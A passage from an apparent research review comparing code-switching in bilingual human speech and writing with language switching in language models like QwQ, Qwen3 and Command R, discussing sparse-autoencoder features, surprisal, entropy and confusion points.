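Here k is the number of neighbours, the w's are the strengths of the three links among u and two of its neighbours, v and w, and the sum covers every pair of neighbours. If a word has two neighbours, with a link of 0.8 to each, and the neighbours have a link of 0.1 to each other, its coefficient is 0.4. If the link between the neighbours is 0.8, the coefficient rises to 0.8. Earlier experiments on words that sound alike had found that people name a word more slowly when its neighbours are closely linked to each other. Xu and colleagues expected the same for neighbours in meaning, so they predicted that speakers would switch to words with lower coefficients than their translations.

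The prediction held in each direction when they simply counted pairs, but by very different margins:

| Switched word | Its translation | Pairs in which the switched word had the lower coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | English | 595 of 909 (65%) |
| English | Mandarin | 1,511 of 2,839 (53%) |
| Spanish | English | 148 of 258 (57%) |
| English | Spanish | 387 of 623 (62%) |

When Xu and colleagues compared the average size of the difference, it was significant only for switches into Mandarin and into Spanish. Switching from Mandarin into English, the direction that matters most for comparison with QwQ, gave the weakest result of the four. Xu and colleagues also counted every word in a different language from the previous word as a switch. In a Mandarin sentence containing "apply 那个 job" ("apply for that job"), 那个 counted as a switch into Mandarin, although the speaker was only continuing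 the Mandarin sentence. Some of the stronger Mandarin result may come from words like this, which speakers did not choose over an English equivalent. The translations came from Google Translate and fitted the context about 80% of the time.

Fricke, Kroll and Dussias (2016) found that speakers in the Miami conversations slowed down just before switching language. They also pronounced some consonants more like those of the language they were about to use, which suggests that the language was becoming more active before they said its first word. The slowing is harder to interpret, because speakers may slow down when they can't find the next word and then switch to get around the problem, or they may have already decided to switch and be preparing the other language.

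### Words that belong to both languages

The linguist Michael Clyne, who studied German and Dutch speakers in Australia, proposed that a word shared by both languages can cause a switch. He called such words triggers, and they include cognates, loanwords and proper names. In "Wir wohnen jetzt in Melbourne and we like it there", the speaker switches from German to English after "Melbourne", a name that is the same in both languages. Clyne thought a trigger could affect the word before it as well as the word after it, because the speaker might already be anticipating the trigger.

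In 2006 Mirjam Broersma and Kees de Bot objected that this doesn't fit how people plan speech. In most models of speech production, speakers select their words, and with them the language, before putting the words in order. A shared word should therefore make the other language more active while the speaker is selecting words for the whole clause. In their version, a trigger makes a switch more likely anywhere in its clause, including on words that aren't next to it.

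Broersma and de Bot tested both versions on conversations between speakers of Dutch and Moroccan Arabic, two unrelated languages that share few words apart from names and loanwords. Speakers switched more often on words directly after a trigger, as Clyne had predicted, but not on words directly before one. They also switched more often in clauses containing a trigger. Broersma and de Bot concluded that their own version explained the data best.

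The corpus can't establish that the shared word caused the switch. Dutch names and loanwords come up when people talk about Dutch schools, offices and shops, and those subjects may make them switch to Dutch even without a shared word. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the subject the same and changing only whether the sentence contains a shared word.

### A "Chinese" feature inside language models

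Researchers can read every number a language model computes, whereas they can't record which words compete in a speaker's mind. After each token, each layer of the model represents the text so far as a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in Qwen3-8B). These numbers rarely mean anything individually, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a separate, smaller network that learns to rewrite the vector as a sum of a few recognisable components.

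The autoencoder multiplies the vector x by a matrix and adds a constant, f = W₁x + b₁, which gives a score for every component in a large dictionary. It then sets the negative scores to zero, a = max(0, f), and rebuilds the vector as x̂ = W₂a + b₂. It is trained to reconstruct x accurately from as few components as possible. In the autoencoders that the Qwen team released with *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the dictionary for Qwen3-8B has about 65,000 components, of which at most 50 or 100 are active at once. Each component, which researchers call a feature, corresponds to a column d of W₂, a direction in the space of vectors.

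In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) looked for features tied to one language. They computed each feature's average activity on Chinese text and subtracted its average on text in other languages. They classified the features with the largest difference as Chinese.

They then gave five models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3 families nearly 35,000 prompts in languages including Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese. The answers should have contained no Chinese, but Chinese characters appeared in some of them, most often in the Thai and Arabic ones. In the answers with Chinese characters, the average score of the Chinese feature (f, before negative values become zero) rose over the tokens leading up to the first Chinese one. *Qwen-Scope* repeats the analysis and calls the high score a possible "precursor" of the switch.

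To see whether the feature affected the output, Deng and colleagues replaced the final-layer vector at the token just before the switch with

x′ = x − λd,

where d is the direction of the Chinese feature and λ sets how much of it to remove. Larger values of λ prevented more switches. Subtracting an English feature instead had hardly any effect, so the result doesn't come from disturbing the model at random. *Qwen-Scope* gives a single example of the same technique, in which suppressing one Chinese feature removed the stray Chinese from an English answer.

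### An early sign or a cause

The rise resembles the changes in speech that Fricke and colleagues found before a switch, but it would look much the same if something else had started the switch and the feature only reflected it. The model computes the next token from the vector at the last token before a switch. If the next token is likely to be Chinese, we should expect a feature associated with Chinese to be high in that vector.

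The subtraction has a similar limitation. Leaving out a rescaling step, a model scores each possible next token v by multiplying its final vector by an output vector u for that token. Removing the feature changes the score to

u·x′ = u·x − λ(u·d).

Suppose a Chinese token's score is 1 higher than the best Thai token's, so the Chinese token is about 2.7 times as probable. If the subtraction lowers the Chinese token's score by 2 and leaves the Thai token's unchanged, the Thai token becomes about 2.7 times as probable instead. This happens regardless of why the Chinese token was ahead. The experiment therefore shows that the feature's direction contributes to the choice of a Chinese token, but it intervenes too late to show what started the switch.

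The rise over earlier tokens is more informative, because those tokens came out in the right language. But the published curve is an average, so it would rise gradually even if the feature jumped abruptly in every answer, three tokens before the switch in some and one token before it in others. Deng and colleagues also drew the curve only from answers that went on to switch. To call the feature a precursor, we would need to know how often it rises just as high and no Chinese follows.

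The Qwen team used a stronger test on a different fault, in which a model repeats itself endlessly. They compared the relevant features in repetitive and normal answers, then found that suppressing them reduced repetition and amplifying them made normal answers repetitive. For language switching, they report only suppression. To test whether the Chinese feature can start a switch, researchers could amplify it in the middle of an ordinary Thai answer, several tokens before any Chinese was likely.

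Training gives somewhat better evidence that the feature matters. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned models with a penalty whenever a Chinese feature rose above its usual level in non-Chinese text, and did the same for Russian and Korean. This more than halved unwanted switching in 23 of 30 comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning. In one, Qwen3-1.7B's switches into Korean fell from 0.36% of answers to none. Directly penalising the probability of tokens in the unwanted language did less well in all 30 comparisons. Lowering the internal feature therefore seems to do more than make the unwanted tokens less likely, although the two penalties may not have been equally strong.

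In another variant, they trained models to strengthen the features of the language the models were supposed to use. This helped too, but less than weakening the other language. The researchers imposed that suppression through training, so its success doesn't show that models normally keep to one language by suppressing the others, as bilingual speakers are thought to do.

These switches also differ from those in reasoning traces. After ordinary fine-tuning, 0.5% to 1.2% of answers contained unwanted Chinese, whereas most of QwQ's answers to Chinese prompts contained a switch. The Qwen-3 models ran with reasoning mode off. All the models chose tokens by sampling, so some of their switches, unlike QwQ's, may have occurred because an unlikely token was picked by chance. Tracking an English feature through QwQ's polar-coordinates solution, from 正x轴 to "positive x-axis", would test the parallel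 on the kind of switch it is supposed to explain.

### Accessible words and shared words in models

Accessibility has no direct equivalent in a model, because every token takes one pass through the same layers and no word takes longer to retrieve than another. Probability is the natural substitute, but using it at the switch point to explain the switch is circular. QwQ always wrote the most probable token, so calling *undefined* more accessible than its Chinese synonyms only restates how the model picked it.

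De Bruin and colleagues avoided this circularity by measuring naming times in one block and language choice in another. The same design would work for QwQ. Researchers could block English while it solves problems, record the probability of each Chinese term, then unblock English and see whether it switches at the low-probability terms. Li and colleagues blocked English, but they used the results to compare accuracy.

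Megan Gross and Margarita Kaushanskaya found in 2015 that bilingual children were less likely to name a picture in their weaker language if that language had several names for it. A similar comparison could test whether QwQ wrote *undefined* because two Chinese synonyms split the probability between them. If so, QwQ should switch more often at concepts with several Chinese names than at equally common concepts with only one. This would match the children's behaviour, but the cause might differ, because synonyms could split the probability even if no Chinese word were hard to retrieve.

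Nobody appears to have tested whether shared words trigger switches in reasoning models. The idea is plausible because a name such as *Cauchy* or a function such as *sin* can be the same token in Chinese and English text, and text in either language commonly follows it. Mathematics written in Chinese contains many such names and functions. But mathematics written in English contains the same formulas and function names, and QwQ almost never switched into Chinese after them. Shared symbols therefore can't be enough by themselves, and at most they could make a switch into English more likely when something else already favours it.

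Researchers could run a first test on Li and colleagues' traces by putting back the formulas and function names that the switch count leaves out. They could then compare the total probability of English just after these items with its probability at similar points in the same solution. This would hold the subject constant, which Broersma and de Bot couldn't do with conversations. Inserted English words such as "perhaps" need separate treatment, because the model is then continuing a text that already contains English, whether or not the two languages share the word.

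## Unpredictable words as switch points in human speech and writing

How quickly a word comes to mind also depends on the sentence around it. *Basement* is easier to retrieve after "the washing machines are down in the" than on its own, and naming times from picture experiments don't capture that difference. Researchers who study real conversations and forum posts therefore estimate how predictable a word is in its sentence, either by asking people to guess it or by computing its probability with a language model.

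### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of a word w is the negative logarithm of its probability in the context C that precedes it:

s(w) = −log₂ P(w | C).

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the probability, so a word with a surprisal of 10 bits has a probability of about one in a thousand.

Entropy describes the position before anyone has filled it. It is the average surprisal of all the words that could come next, weighted by their probabilities:

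H = −Σ P(w | C) log₂ P(w | C).

The formula is the same as the one for how mixed a reasoning trace is, but there the probabilities were shares of lines in each language, and here they belong to possible next words. Two invented sentences show how far surprisal and entropy can differ:

| Sentence so far | Possible next words | Actual next word | Surprisal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The laundry room is in the" | *basement* 97%; *attic*, *garage* and *lobby* 1% each | *attic* | 6.6 bits | 0.24 bits |
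| "For my birthday I'd like a" | *bike* 50%; 1,024 other words share the rest equally | *bike* | 1 bit | 6 bits |

*Attic* is a surprising word at a point where the next word seemed almost certain (low entropy), while *bike* is the most likely word at a point where a thousand others were possible (high entropy). If people switch languages at words with high surprisal, the reason probably has to do with the particular word, but if they switch where entropy is high, it may have to do with choosing among many words.

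### Guessing the last word in Czech-English conversations

Myslín and Levy (2015), in *Codeswitching and predictability of meaning in discourse*, used human guesses to measure predictability. Their data were three hours of conversation among five Czech-English bilinguals in California, recorded with their consent at unannounced times over two months. The analysis covers only the two oldest speakers, aged 55 and 60, who had learned English after emigrating in their early thirties and still spoke mostly Czech. Most of their switches were for the last word of a phrase.

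In one exchange, a speaker tries to dissuade a friend from going out with a woman. He says *Tady vidíš, že ona je in need* ("Here you see that she is in need") and then *A potřebuje entertainment* ("And she needs entertainment"). He expresses need in English when the idea is new, then in Czech a moment later, when the new information is what she needs. He clearly knew the Czech word, so a lexical gap can't explain the first switch.

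Myslín and Levy took 253 phrases that ended in a single English word and 472 that stayed in Czech throughout. They replaced each final word with a tone and played the conversations to eleven other bilinguals of similar background. The listeners had six tries to guess each word and could answer in either language, because the aim was to measure how predictable the meaning was. They then heard the real word, so they always knew what the speakers had said so far. On average, 25.4% of listeners guessed the word when it was English, and 41.9% when it was Czech.

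That gap could have another cause. For example, speakers might switch mostly on nouns, and nouns might be hard to guess. Myslín and Levy therefore fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a switch while the others stay constant. It had ten controls, including part of speech, word length, word frequency in the two languages, concreteness, who else was in the room, and the language the speakers had last used to mention the same thing.

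Unpredictability still mattered, with a coefficient of 0.61 for one speaker and 1.76 for the other. These coefficients apply to a difference of two standard deviations, roughly that between a word that 86% of the guessers got right and a word that 14% got right. For the word that was harder to guess, the odds of a switch to English were 1.8 times as high for the first speaker (e^0.61) and 5.8 times as high for the second (e^1.76). Only part of speech did more to explain the switches.

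The result for the first speaker narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.06). Myslín and Levy also tested whether the effect would hold for Czech-English bilinguals in general. Their analysis filled in some missing word ratings partly at random, so they ran it ten times and got p-values between 0.03 and 0.07. Two speakers are too few for any test to show much about a population.

The evidence from the controls on accessibility was mixed. The speakers tended to use whichever language had the shorter word, as one would expect if they were saving effort, but they showed no detectable preference for the language with the more common word.

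### Chinese sentences with the English taken out

A guessing game measures how predictable a meaning is, and a meaning can be more predictable than any word for it. Suppose a reader is certain that the next word in a Chinese solution will mean "undefined" but thinks 无意义 and 未定义 are equally likely. Then the meaning has a surprisal of zero, while each word has a surprisal of 1 bit.

Calvillo, Fang and colleagues (2020) measured the surprisal of words in *Surprisal Predicts Code-Switching in Chinese-English Bilingual Text*. They built the corpus of student forum posts that contains the *basement* sentence. They started with 4,740 sentences that included some English and removed those whose English was a proper name, internet slang or something with no clear Chinese equivalent, which left 1,690.

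An English word in a Chinese sentence is improbable simply because it is English, so its surprisal would be high whatever caused the switch. Calvillo and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating how surprising the Chinese word would have been if the writer hadn't switched. They used the corpus's Chinese translations, which five bilingual students had produced. Native speakers rated a sample of 500 at about 4 out of 5 for both accuracy and fluency.

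For each translated sentence, Calvillo and colleagues then looked for a partner sentence with a similar grammatical structure that had originally been written in Chinese. One student had written 整个 house 家具齐全 ("whole house fully furnished"). The translation replaced *house* with 房子, and the partner sentence was 全部木头地板，干净 ("all wood floors, clean"). They compared 房子 with 木头 ("wood"), both nouns between a determiner and another noun. They found partners for 1,476 sentences.

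They computed surprisal with a 5-gram model, which estimates a word's probability from the four words before it, using counts from a large body of text, in this case the Chinese Wikipedia. A regression then had to tell the translated sentences from their partners:

| Property of the Chinese word | Coefficient | Change in the odds of a switch | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.37 | × 1.45 | below 0.001 |
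| Length in characters | 0.47 | × 1.60 | below 0.001 |
| Rarity | 0.21 | × 1.23 | 0.055 |

As before, the coefficients apply to a difference of two standard deviations. For a word with otherwise even odds, going from one standard deviation below the average surprisal to one above it raises the probability of a switch from about 45% to 55%. This is a reliable effect but a modest one. (Longer sentences also contained more switches, which Calvillo and colleagues take as a sign of mental load.)

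Entropy didn't predict switching. Adding it to the other factors didn't improve Calvillo and colleagues' regression, and it wasn't significant even as the only predictor. They had expected an effect because choosing a word should be harder when there are many possibilities.

Their explanation is that writers already know what they want to say. To a model that has only seen "the laundry room is in the", the next word could be *basement*, *garage* or *lobby*. The student who lives in the building knows where the laundry room is, and has only to decide how to say it. The entropy that would matter to her is

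H = −Σ P(w | C, m) log₂ P(w | C, m),

where m is the meaning she has in mind, and this may be close to zero where the ordinary entropy is high. Calvillo and colleagues concede that the same objection applies to surprisal. They interpret the surprisal effect as the help that the preceding words give in retrieving the next one, over and above the help that comes from knowing the meaning.

The matching may also have hidden an effect of entropy. Calvillo and colleagues chose partner sentences with the same parts of speech around the critical word, and how many words could come next depends heavily on grammar. In any case, the explanation applies only to people. A language model draws its next token from the distribution whose entropy researchers measure, so entropy could matter where a model switches language even if it doesn't matter where a student does.

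### Whether the English word was any easier

Calvillo and colleagues propose that an unpredictable Chinese word takes effort to produce, which leaves the writer with less capacity to hold back English. If people switch because English is easier at that moment, the English word should be more predictable than the Chinese word it replaces, but Calvillo and colleagues measured predictability only in Chinese.

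Bhattacharya added English to the analysis. The researchers translated every sentence in the corpus into English with a program called Youdao and checked that the word the student had switched to still appeared in the translation. They trained one 5-gram model on the English Wikipedia and another on the Chinese Wikipedia.

The earlier finding held with the Chinese model, but the effect was small. At a switch, the Chinese word had about 1 bit more surprisal than the word in the same position in the partner sentence, so it was roughly half as probable. Both were much harder to predict than the other words in the partner sentences, the word at the switch by 4.4 bits and its counterpart by 3.4. Most of the unpredictability at switch points therefore comes with the kind of position, often one for a noun, and less than a quarter is specific to the sentences in which someone switched.

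The English words that writers switched to were longer and rarer than average, and they had 11.2 bits more surprisal than the average English word. They were also less predictable than their Chinese equivalents, even after allowing for the general difference between the two languages. Bhattacharya found the same in speech, using 6,171 switched utterances from SEAME, a collection of Mandarin-English conversations and interviews from South-East Asia. The English words in those utterances had 6.5 bits more surprisal than the average English word. If surprisal measures difficulty, these speakers and writers were switching to the harder word, which suggests that ease of production isn't the only reason they switched.

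How strongly the *basement* example counts depends on what the word is compared with. Predictable words like *the* and *a* are common in English and lower its average surprisal. Chinese has no articles, so almost any English noun may look more surprising relative to the English average than its Chinese translation does relative to the Chinese average. The corpus also includes English translations of the partner sentences, and comparing *basement* with nouns from those would be fairer than comparing it with the average English word.

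The language models are another reason for doubt. The English one was trained on 101 million words and the Chinese one on 360 million, and rare words tend to be less predictable for a model trained on less text. This can't fully explain the pattern in the forum posts, because GPT-2, a much stronger model, gave the same result. For speech, however, the models were trained on only 170,000 and 190,000 words of telephone conversation, each about the length of a long novel, so many everyday nouns would hardly occur in the training text.

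Even a bigger model trained on Wikipedia would be a poor guide to which words a student sees often. *Basement* may be rare in an encyclopedia, but a writer who has just spent a month looking for a flat in Pittsburgh will have read it every day, and it can still be the first word that comes to mind. General word frequency also didn't predict people's choices in de Bruin and colleagues' picture-naming study.

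The measured surprise also depends partly on the translator. When the researchers used Google Translate instead of Youdao, the English was less fluent and more surprising. For SEAME, they also relied on machine translation into Chinese. They had tested this on 148 of the forum sentences, and two bilinguals judged the machine translation at least as good as the human one in 80% of cases, but transcribed conversation is harder to translate than forum posts.

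Unpredictable words may also lack a close Chinese equivalent, which would be another reason to switch at them. In *On the communicative utility of code-switching*, Li, Scontras and Futrell (2024) note that an American basement usually belongs to a single-family house, which is much less common in China. They placed English and Chinese words in a shared space where words with similar meanings lie close together, then measured the distance from each of 176 switched nouns in the same forum corpus to the nearest Chinese word. The average distance was 1.06, against 1.03 for the translated nouns from the partner sentences. The difference is only about 3%, and positions in such a space are less reliable for rare words. Human ratings of precision for this corpus gave little support to this explanation, though the raters often disagreed.

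### A warning to the listener

Myslín and Levy think that people switch at unpredictable words partly for the listener's benefit. Listeners are most likely to misunderstand at such words, and an English word among Czech ones stands out, much as a stressed word does. Linguists call this kind of adjustment audience design. Bhattacharya also favours this explanation but calls that part of the argument speculative.

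The Czech speakers' background gives it some support. They had learned English as adults and still spoke mostly Czech, so if they were only looking for the easier word, we would expect them to stay in Czech when a word was difficult. After some 25 years in California, though, many English words may have become easier for them than the Czech ones. Myslín and Levy add that switching languages itself takes effort, so a speaker who wanted to save effort would avoid it. This argument is weaker, because people who are free to name pictures in either language are faster overall than people who must keep to one.

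In *Expecting the unexpected*, Tomić and Valdés Kroff (2021) tested whether 30 Spanish-English bilinguals in Florida took a language switch as a warning of an unpredictable word. Each participant saw two pictures, one of something with a common name and one of something with a rare name, and heard an instruction to choose one. The instruction began either *Encuentra el dibujo de un* or *Encuentra el drawing of a* ("Find the drawing of a").

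An eye-tracker recorded where they looked just before they could react to the name itself. After all-Spanish instructions, they tended to look at the picture with the common name, as people in such experiments usually do. After *drawing*, they looked more at the picture with the rare name, so the switch had evidently led them to expect a less common word. The speaker in the recordings paused for about 22 milliseconds before switching, which may have contributed, although Tomić and Valdés Kroff think it unlikely.

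To work well as a warning, a switch should be noticeable without making the sentence much harder to understand. Eva Moreno and colleagues (2002) recorded brain responses to English sentences in which the expected last word appeared in Spanish. According to *Are All Code-Switches Processed Alike?*, the Spanish word produced a late response, which Moreno and colleagues associated with improbable events, rather than the earlier response typical of a word whose meaning is hard to fit into the sentence. People seem to have noticed the change of language without having trouble with the meaning.

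Listeners can also tell to some extent when a switch is coming. In *¿Sabes si viene un code-switch?*, Salig, Valdés Kroff and colleagues (2026) played bilinguals clips from real conversations in Miami that stopped before the last word of a Spanish phrase. They then asked which language would come next. After hearing 30 seconds of conversation, participants answered "English" for 37.5% of the phrases that did switch and 23.5% of those that didn't. When they heard only the unfinished phrase, the figures were 41% and 42%, so they could not tell the difference. Listeners who have followed the conversation may therefore be partly prepared for a switch, which would make it less disruptive.

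The benefit seems to extend to memory. In *Bilinguals have better recall for code-switched information* (Salig, Valdés Kroff and colleagues, 2025), 177 Spanish-English bilinguals listened to short stories and conversations and retold them. They remembered details better from sentences that switched language. The study also found some evidence that this advantage was larger for people who code-switch more in daily life. If switches were memorable only because they sound odd, the advantage should have been larger for people who rarely hear them.

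Before playing the recordings with language switches, the researchers told about half the participants that the speakers had switched whenever a red circle appeared on a screen at random moments. Anyone who believed this had no reason to treat a switch as a hint about what was important, yet the explanation made no apparent difference to what people remembered. Listeners may respond to switches out of habit, without asking why the speaker switched.

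Such a habit could develop even if no speaker switched for a listener's sake. People also expect an unfamiliar or rare word after "um", though few would say that speakers hesitate in order to help listeners. Tomić and Valdés Kroff suggest that switching may have begun as a way to make speaking easier, that listeners then learned which words tend to follow a switch, and that some speakers later began to use switches deliberately.

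The two explanations make different predictions only when a word is hard for one person and easy for the other. Suppose a speaker struggles to recall the name of a tool that her listener is holding. If she switches to make speaking easier, she should switch here, but if she switches to warn the listener, she has no reason to. In forum posts and recorded conversations, words that are hard to predict are often also hard to retrieve, so both explanations predict switches in the same places.

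## High-entropy tokens as switch points in models

A common claim is that language models change language where they are uncertain which token comes next. Researchers can check this by reading the model's probabilities at a switch point. The claim resembles the finding that people switch at unpredictable words. In the Chinese-English forum posts, however, the surprisal of the replaced word predicted switching, and entropy didn't.

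### Nine switch points from 2024

The claim goes back to *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024), in which Marchisio, Ko and colleagues at the AI company Cohere studied models that answer in a language the user didn't want. They treated this as an error and coined the term "confusion point" for the place where it starts, because linguists use "switch point" for intentional changes.

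To see where these errors begin, they gave 15 Chinese prompts to Command R, a Cohere chat model that wasn't trained in long reasoning, and had it write 100 tokens for each. English appeared in five of the answers, at nine confusion points.

| | 9 confusion points | 1,491 other points |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 1.228 | 0.356 |
| Average number of tokens available for sampling | 3.56 | 1.61 |

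Overall uncertainty was no higher in answers that contained English than in those that didn't (0.353 against 0.365), so the extra uncertainty was confined to the confusion points. Marchisio and colleagues concluded that when many tokens are about equally likely, top-p sampling can include an English one among its candidates and sometimes select it.

They tested this by changing the temperature, a number by which the program divides every token's score before turning the scores into probabilities. Raising the temperature spreads the probability more evenly across the tokens. In their toy example, the text so far is "the quick brown", and the candidates include *fox* and its Chinese translation 狐狸. At a temperature of 0.3, *fox* is the only token left to sample from, but at 1.0, 狐狸 has a 16% chance of being chosen.

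Command R behaved as expected. Among its answers with no whole line in the wrong language, the share of Chinese ones without a stray English word fell from 95.9% under greedy decoding to about 75% at a temperature of 1.0. (The text of the paper puts the second figure at 69.5%.)

The comparison covers only nine points in five short answers, and it has a flaw that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Sampling can pick a token other than the most likely one only if the most likely one leaves some probability for it. At one of the nine points, Command R wrote *called* in a Chinese sentence, although this was only the third most likely token, with a probability of 22.1%. Two other tokens were at least as likely, so the entropy over the candidates was at least 1.43 bits, and the same would be true if the third token had been Chinese. A fairer comparison would use points where the model also drew one of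 its less likely tokens but stayed in Chinese.

The comparison is also skewed because every switch point begins a word, whereas many of the other 1,491 points fall in the middle or at the end of one. The rest of a word is usually easy to predict from its beginning, which lowers the comparison group's average entropy. Switch points would probably have above-average entropy even if uncertainty had nothing to do with switching.

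### Foreign words that the model ranks first

Even under greedy decoding, Command R put an English word in about 4% of its Chinese answers. Li and colleagues also found that QwQ switched languages frequently under greedy decoding, so random sampling can't be the whole explanation.

Greedy switches would also test the uncertainty claim better. A sampled switch to a less likely token requires some entropy, but a greedy switch doesn't. QwQ could have given *undefined* a probability of 40%, just ahead of its Chinese synonyms, or 99%. If entropy were high at greedy switch points, the method of choosing tokens wouldn't explain it.

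Another experiment by Marchisio and colleagues suggests that greedy decoding causes some switches because it chooses each token by that token's probability alone. Beam search keeps several partial answers and compares their overall probabilities, so it can choose a Chinese word even if the word's first token is only the second most probable. When the team increased the number of partial answers from one (greedy decoding) to ten, the share of Command R's answers without a stray foreign word rose from 97.8% to 99.0%. Running the same comparison on QwQ would show how many of its switches occur because greedy decoding picks an English token over the first token of a Chinese word that is more probable overall.

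*Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how highly a model ranks the foreign token when it slips into another language. Qwen3-8B translated sentences into languages such as Arabic, Korean and Thai, and the test used only sentences whose reference translation contained no Latin letters. At the points where the model slipped, the foreign token ranked first 56.74% of the time, and a token in the expected language was among the top three 99.29% of the time. Greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token, therefore helped very little, reducing the share of answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 4.2%.

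These figures don't show whether the model hesitated, because a ranking doesn't show how close the probabilities were. Suppose the foreign token comes first and two tokens in the expected language come second and third. With probabilities of 36%, 33% and 31%, the entropy is 1.58 bits, and the model could easily have stayed in the expected language. With 97%, 2% and 1%, the entropy is 0.22 bits, and the model is almost certain to produce the foreign token. Both cases would count towards the 56.74% and the 99.29%.

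Zhang and colleagues also describe a source of switches that needs no uncertainty about what to say. A token's score is

score = ‖h‖ × ‖e‖ × cos θ,

where h is the model's final vector, e is the output vector of the token, and θ is the angle between them. A token can thus score highly because its vector points in the right direction or because it is long. Suppose a Thai token and a Chinese one fit equally well, with ‖h‖ cos θ = 10 for both, but their vectors have lengths of 1.0 and 1.1. The scores are 10 and 11, which makes the Chinese token about 2.7 times as probable.

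In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens from languages with little training data. This may help explain why Chinese appears in Thai answers. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't explain switches from Chinese to English, because both languages have many long vectors. Only 4.61% of tokens in Latin letters are in the longest 5%, so vector length would, if anything, make the model more likely to stay in Chinese.

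Their remedy, the gate of the title, is a small network that reads the model's final vector, predicts which scripts would be acceptable for the next token and blocks the others where necessary. It reduced the 4.5% to 0.1% and still allowed 86.7% of the English words that human annotators had judged natural in context. The final vector therefore contains information about whether a foreign word belongs in the sentence, which entropy alone doesn't provide.

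### Changing one token

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) tested how much the switch point matters. They used Llama3-8B, which often answers in English whatever the language of the question. Wherever an answer went into the wrong language, they replaced the first wrong token with the one a multilingually trained version of the model would have written, then let Llama3-8B continue.

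The correction raised the share of answers with every line in the right language from 36.5% to 68.9%, averaged over 15 languages. For Chinese, the share rose from 19.3% to 57.3%. Many answers still had at least one line in the wrong language, and the average remained well below the multilingual version's 96.8%.

The result shows that a single token can determine the language of much of what follows, and suggests that the model's tendency to write in English was often weak enough for one word to overcome. But it doesn't show that the model's prediction was uncertain at the switch point. A model that gives an English token 99% probability may still continue in Chinese if someone inserts a Chinese token instead, because it predicts each token from the text so far.

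Many of these errors probably also differ from the switches in QwQ's reasoning. Only 23.4% of the lines Llama3-8B wrote in answer to Chinese prompts were in Chinese, so it must often have switched to English at or near the beginning rather than mid-sentence.

Nie and colleagues then examined how the preference for English arises inside the model. They used TunedLens, a method that translates the vector at each layer into a prediction of the next token, and added up the probabilities of English tokens and of tokens in the expected language among the ten most likely. English dominated in the early and middle layers, even when the model went on to answer correctly. In correct answers, the expected language overtook English in the last few layers. Before a confusion point, it did not, and English stayed ahead or even gained.

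If English is well ahead in the final layer, there is little uncertainty between the two languages. But the published curves are averages, so they may combine cases where the two languages were close with cases where English was far ahead. Wang, Lange and colleagues also found a lasting preference in reasoning models. When they converted the hidden layers into predictions in a similar way, the mix of scripts closely matched the mix in the finished traces, with a consistent bias towards Latin script. Such a bias could produce switches without any increase in uncertainty just before them.

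### Uncertainty about language and uncertainty about content

Token entropy combines two kinds of uncertainty that matter differently here. If every token belongs to exactly one language, the total splits into two parts:

H(token) = H(language) + Σ P(ℓ) H(token | ℓ).

The first part is the language entropy, which depends only on the total probability of each language. The second is the average entropy within each language ℓ, weighted by that language's probability P(ℓ). To calculate the entropy within Chinese, for example, we take only the Chinese tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to 100%.

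Five invented cases show how the parts can vary:

| Probabilities of the next token | Token entropy | Language entropy | Average within languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese word and its English translation, 50% each | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Four Chinese continuations, 25% each | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| *Undefined* 40%, two Chinese synonyms 35% and 25% | 1.56 bits | 0.97 bits | 0.59 bits |
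| *So*, *but* and their Chinese equivalents, 25% each | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| *Undefined* 97%, one Chinese synonym 3% | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits | 0 bits |

In the first case, the meaning is certain, and the model has two ways to express it. In the second, the next token may be very uncertain, but the model can't switch to English because no English token has any probability. In the fourth, it is uncertain both which language comes next and whether a conclusion or an objection will follow.

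High entropy at a switch point may therefore mean only that a translation is available. The *undefined* case has an entropy of 1.56 bits, although all three options mean the same thing. That is more than the average of 1.228 that Marchisio and colleagues measured at confusion points. A model trained only on Chinese would have lower entropy at the same place, even if it were equally uncertain about the mathematics.

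We can estimate how much this might matter for their result. If *called* was the only English candidate, with 22.1%, and the others were all Chinese, the language entropy at that point was 0.76 bits. The whole difference between confusion points and other points was 0.87. If the other eight points were similar, language entropy would account for most of the difference, leaving little for doubt about what to say. (They don't give the base of their logarithm. With natural logarithms, the figure for *called* would be 0.53, which is still more than half.)

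Even the entropy within a language can reflect a choice between synonyms as well as doubt about content. In the *undefined* case, the remaining 0.59 bits come from the two Chinese synonyms. To separate word choice from doubt about meaning, researchers would have to group tokens by meaning, which is often difficult because a token may be only the first part of a word.

Mathematical text adds a third group, the digits and symbols that belong to neither language. Li and colleagues allow for this in the language entropy that they feed into a probe for predicting useful switches. They rescale the probabilities of English and Chinese to add up to 1, calculate the entropy H′ of the two, and multiply it by the original total q:

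H_final = q × H′, where q = P(English) + P(Chinese).

H_final is exactly the part of the language entropy that concerns the choice between English and Chinese. The rest is uncertainty about whether a word or a symbol comes next. If a symbol has a probability of 60% and each language has 20%, the uncertainty about word or symbol is 0.97 bits and H_final is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 bits. They add up to 1.37 bits, the entropy over all three groups. Without multiplying by the probability of a word, a point where an equals sign was 99% certain would score a full bit if the remaining 1% were split evenly between the languages.

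Wang, Lange and colleagues found that harder problems produce more mixed traces, but their entropy over lines measures none of these quantities. So the finding doesn't show that models switch where they are uncertain.

### Forks in the reasoning

If high-entropy tokens mark real decisions about how to solve a problem, switching language at them would suggest more than a choice between translations. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that these tokens do mark such decisions. They had Qwen3-8B solve problems from the American AIME mathematics competition and measured the entropy of more than a million tokens. About half had an entropy below 0.01, while a fifth were above 0.672.

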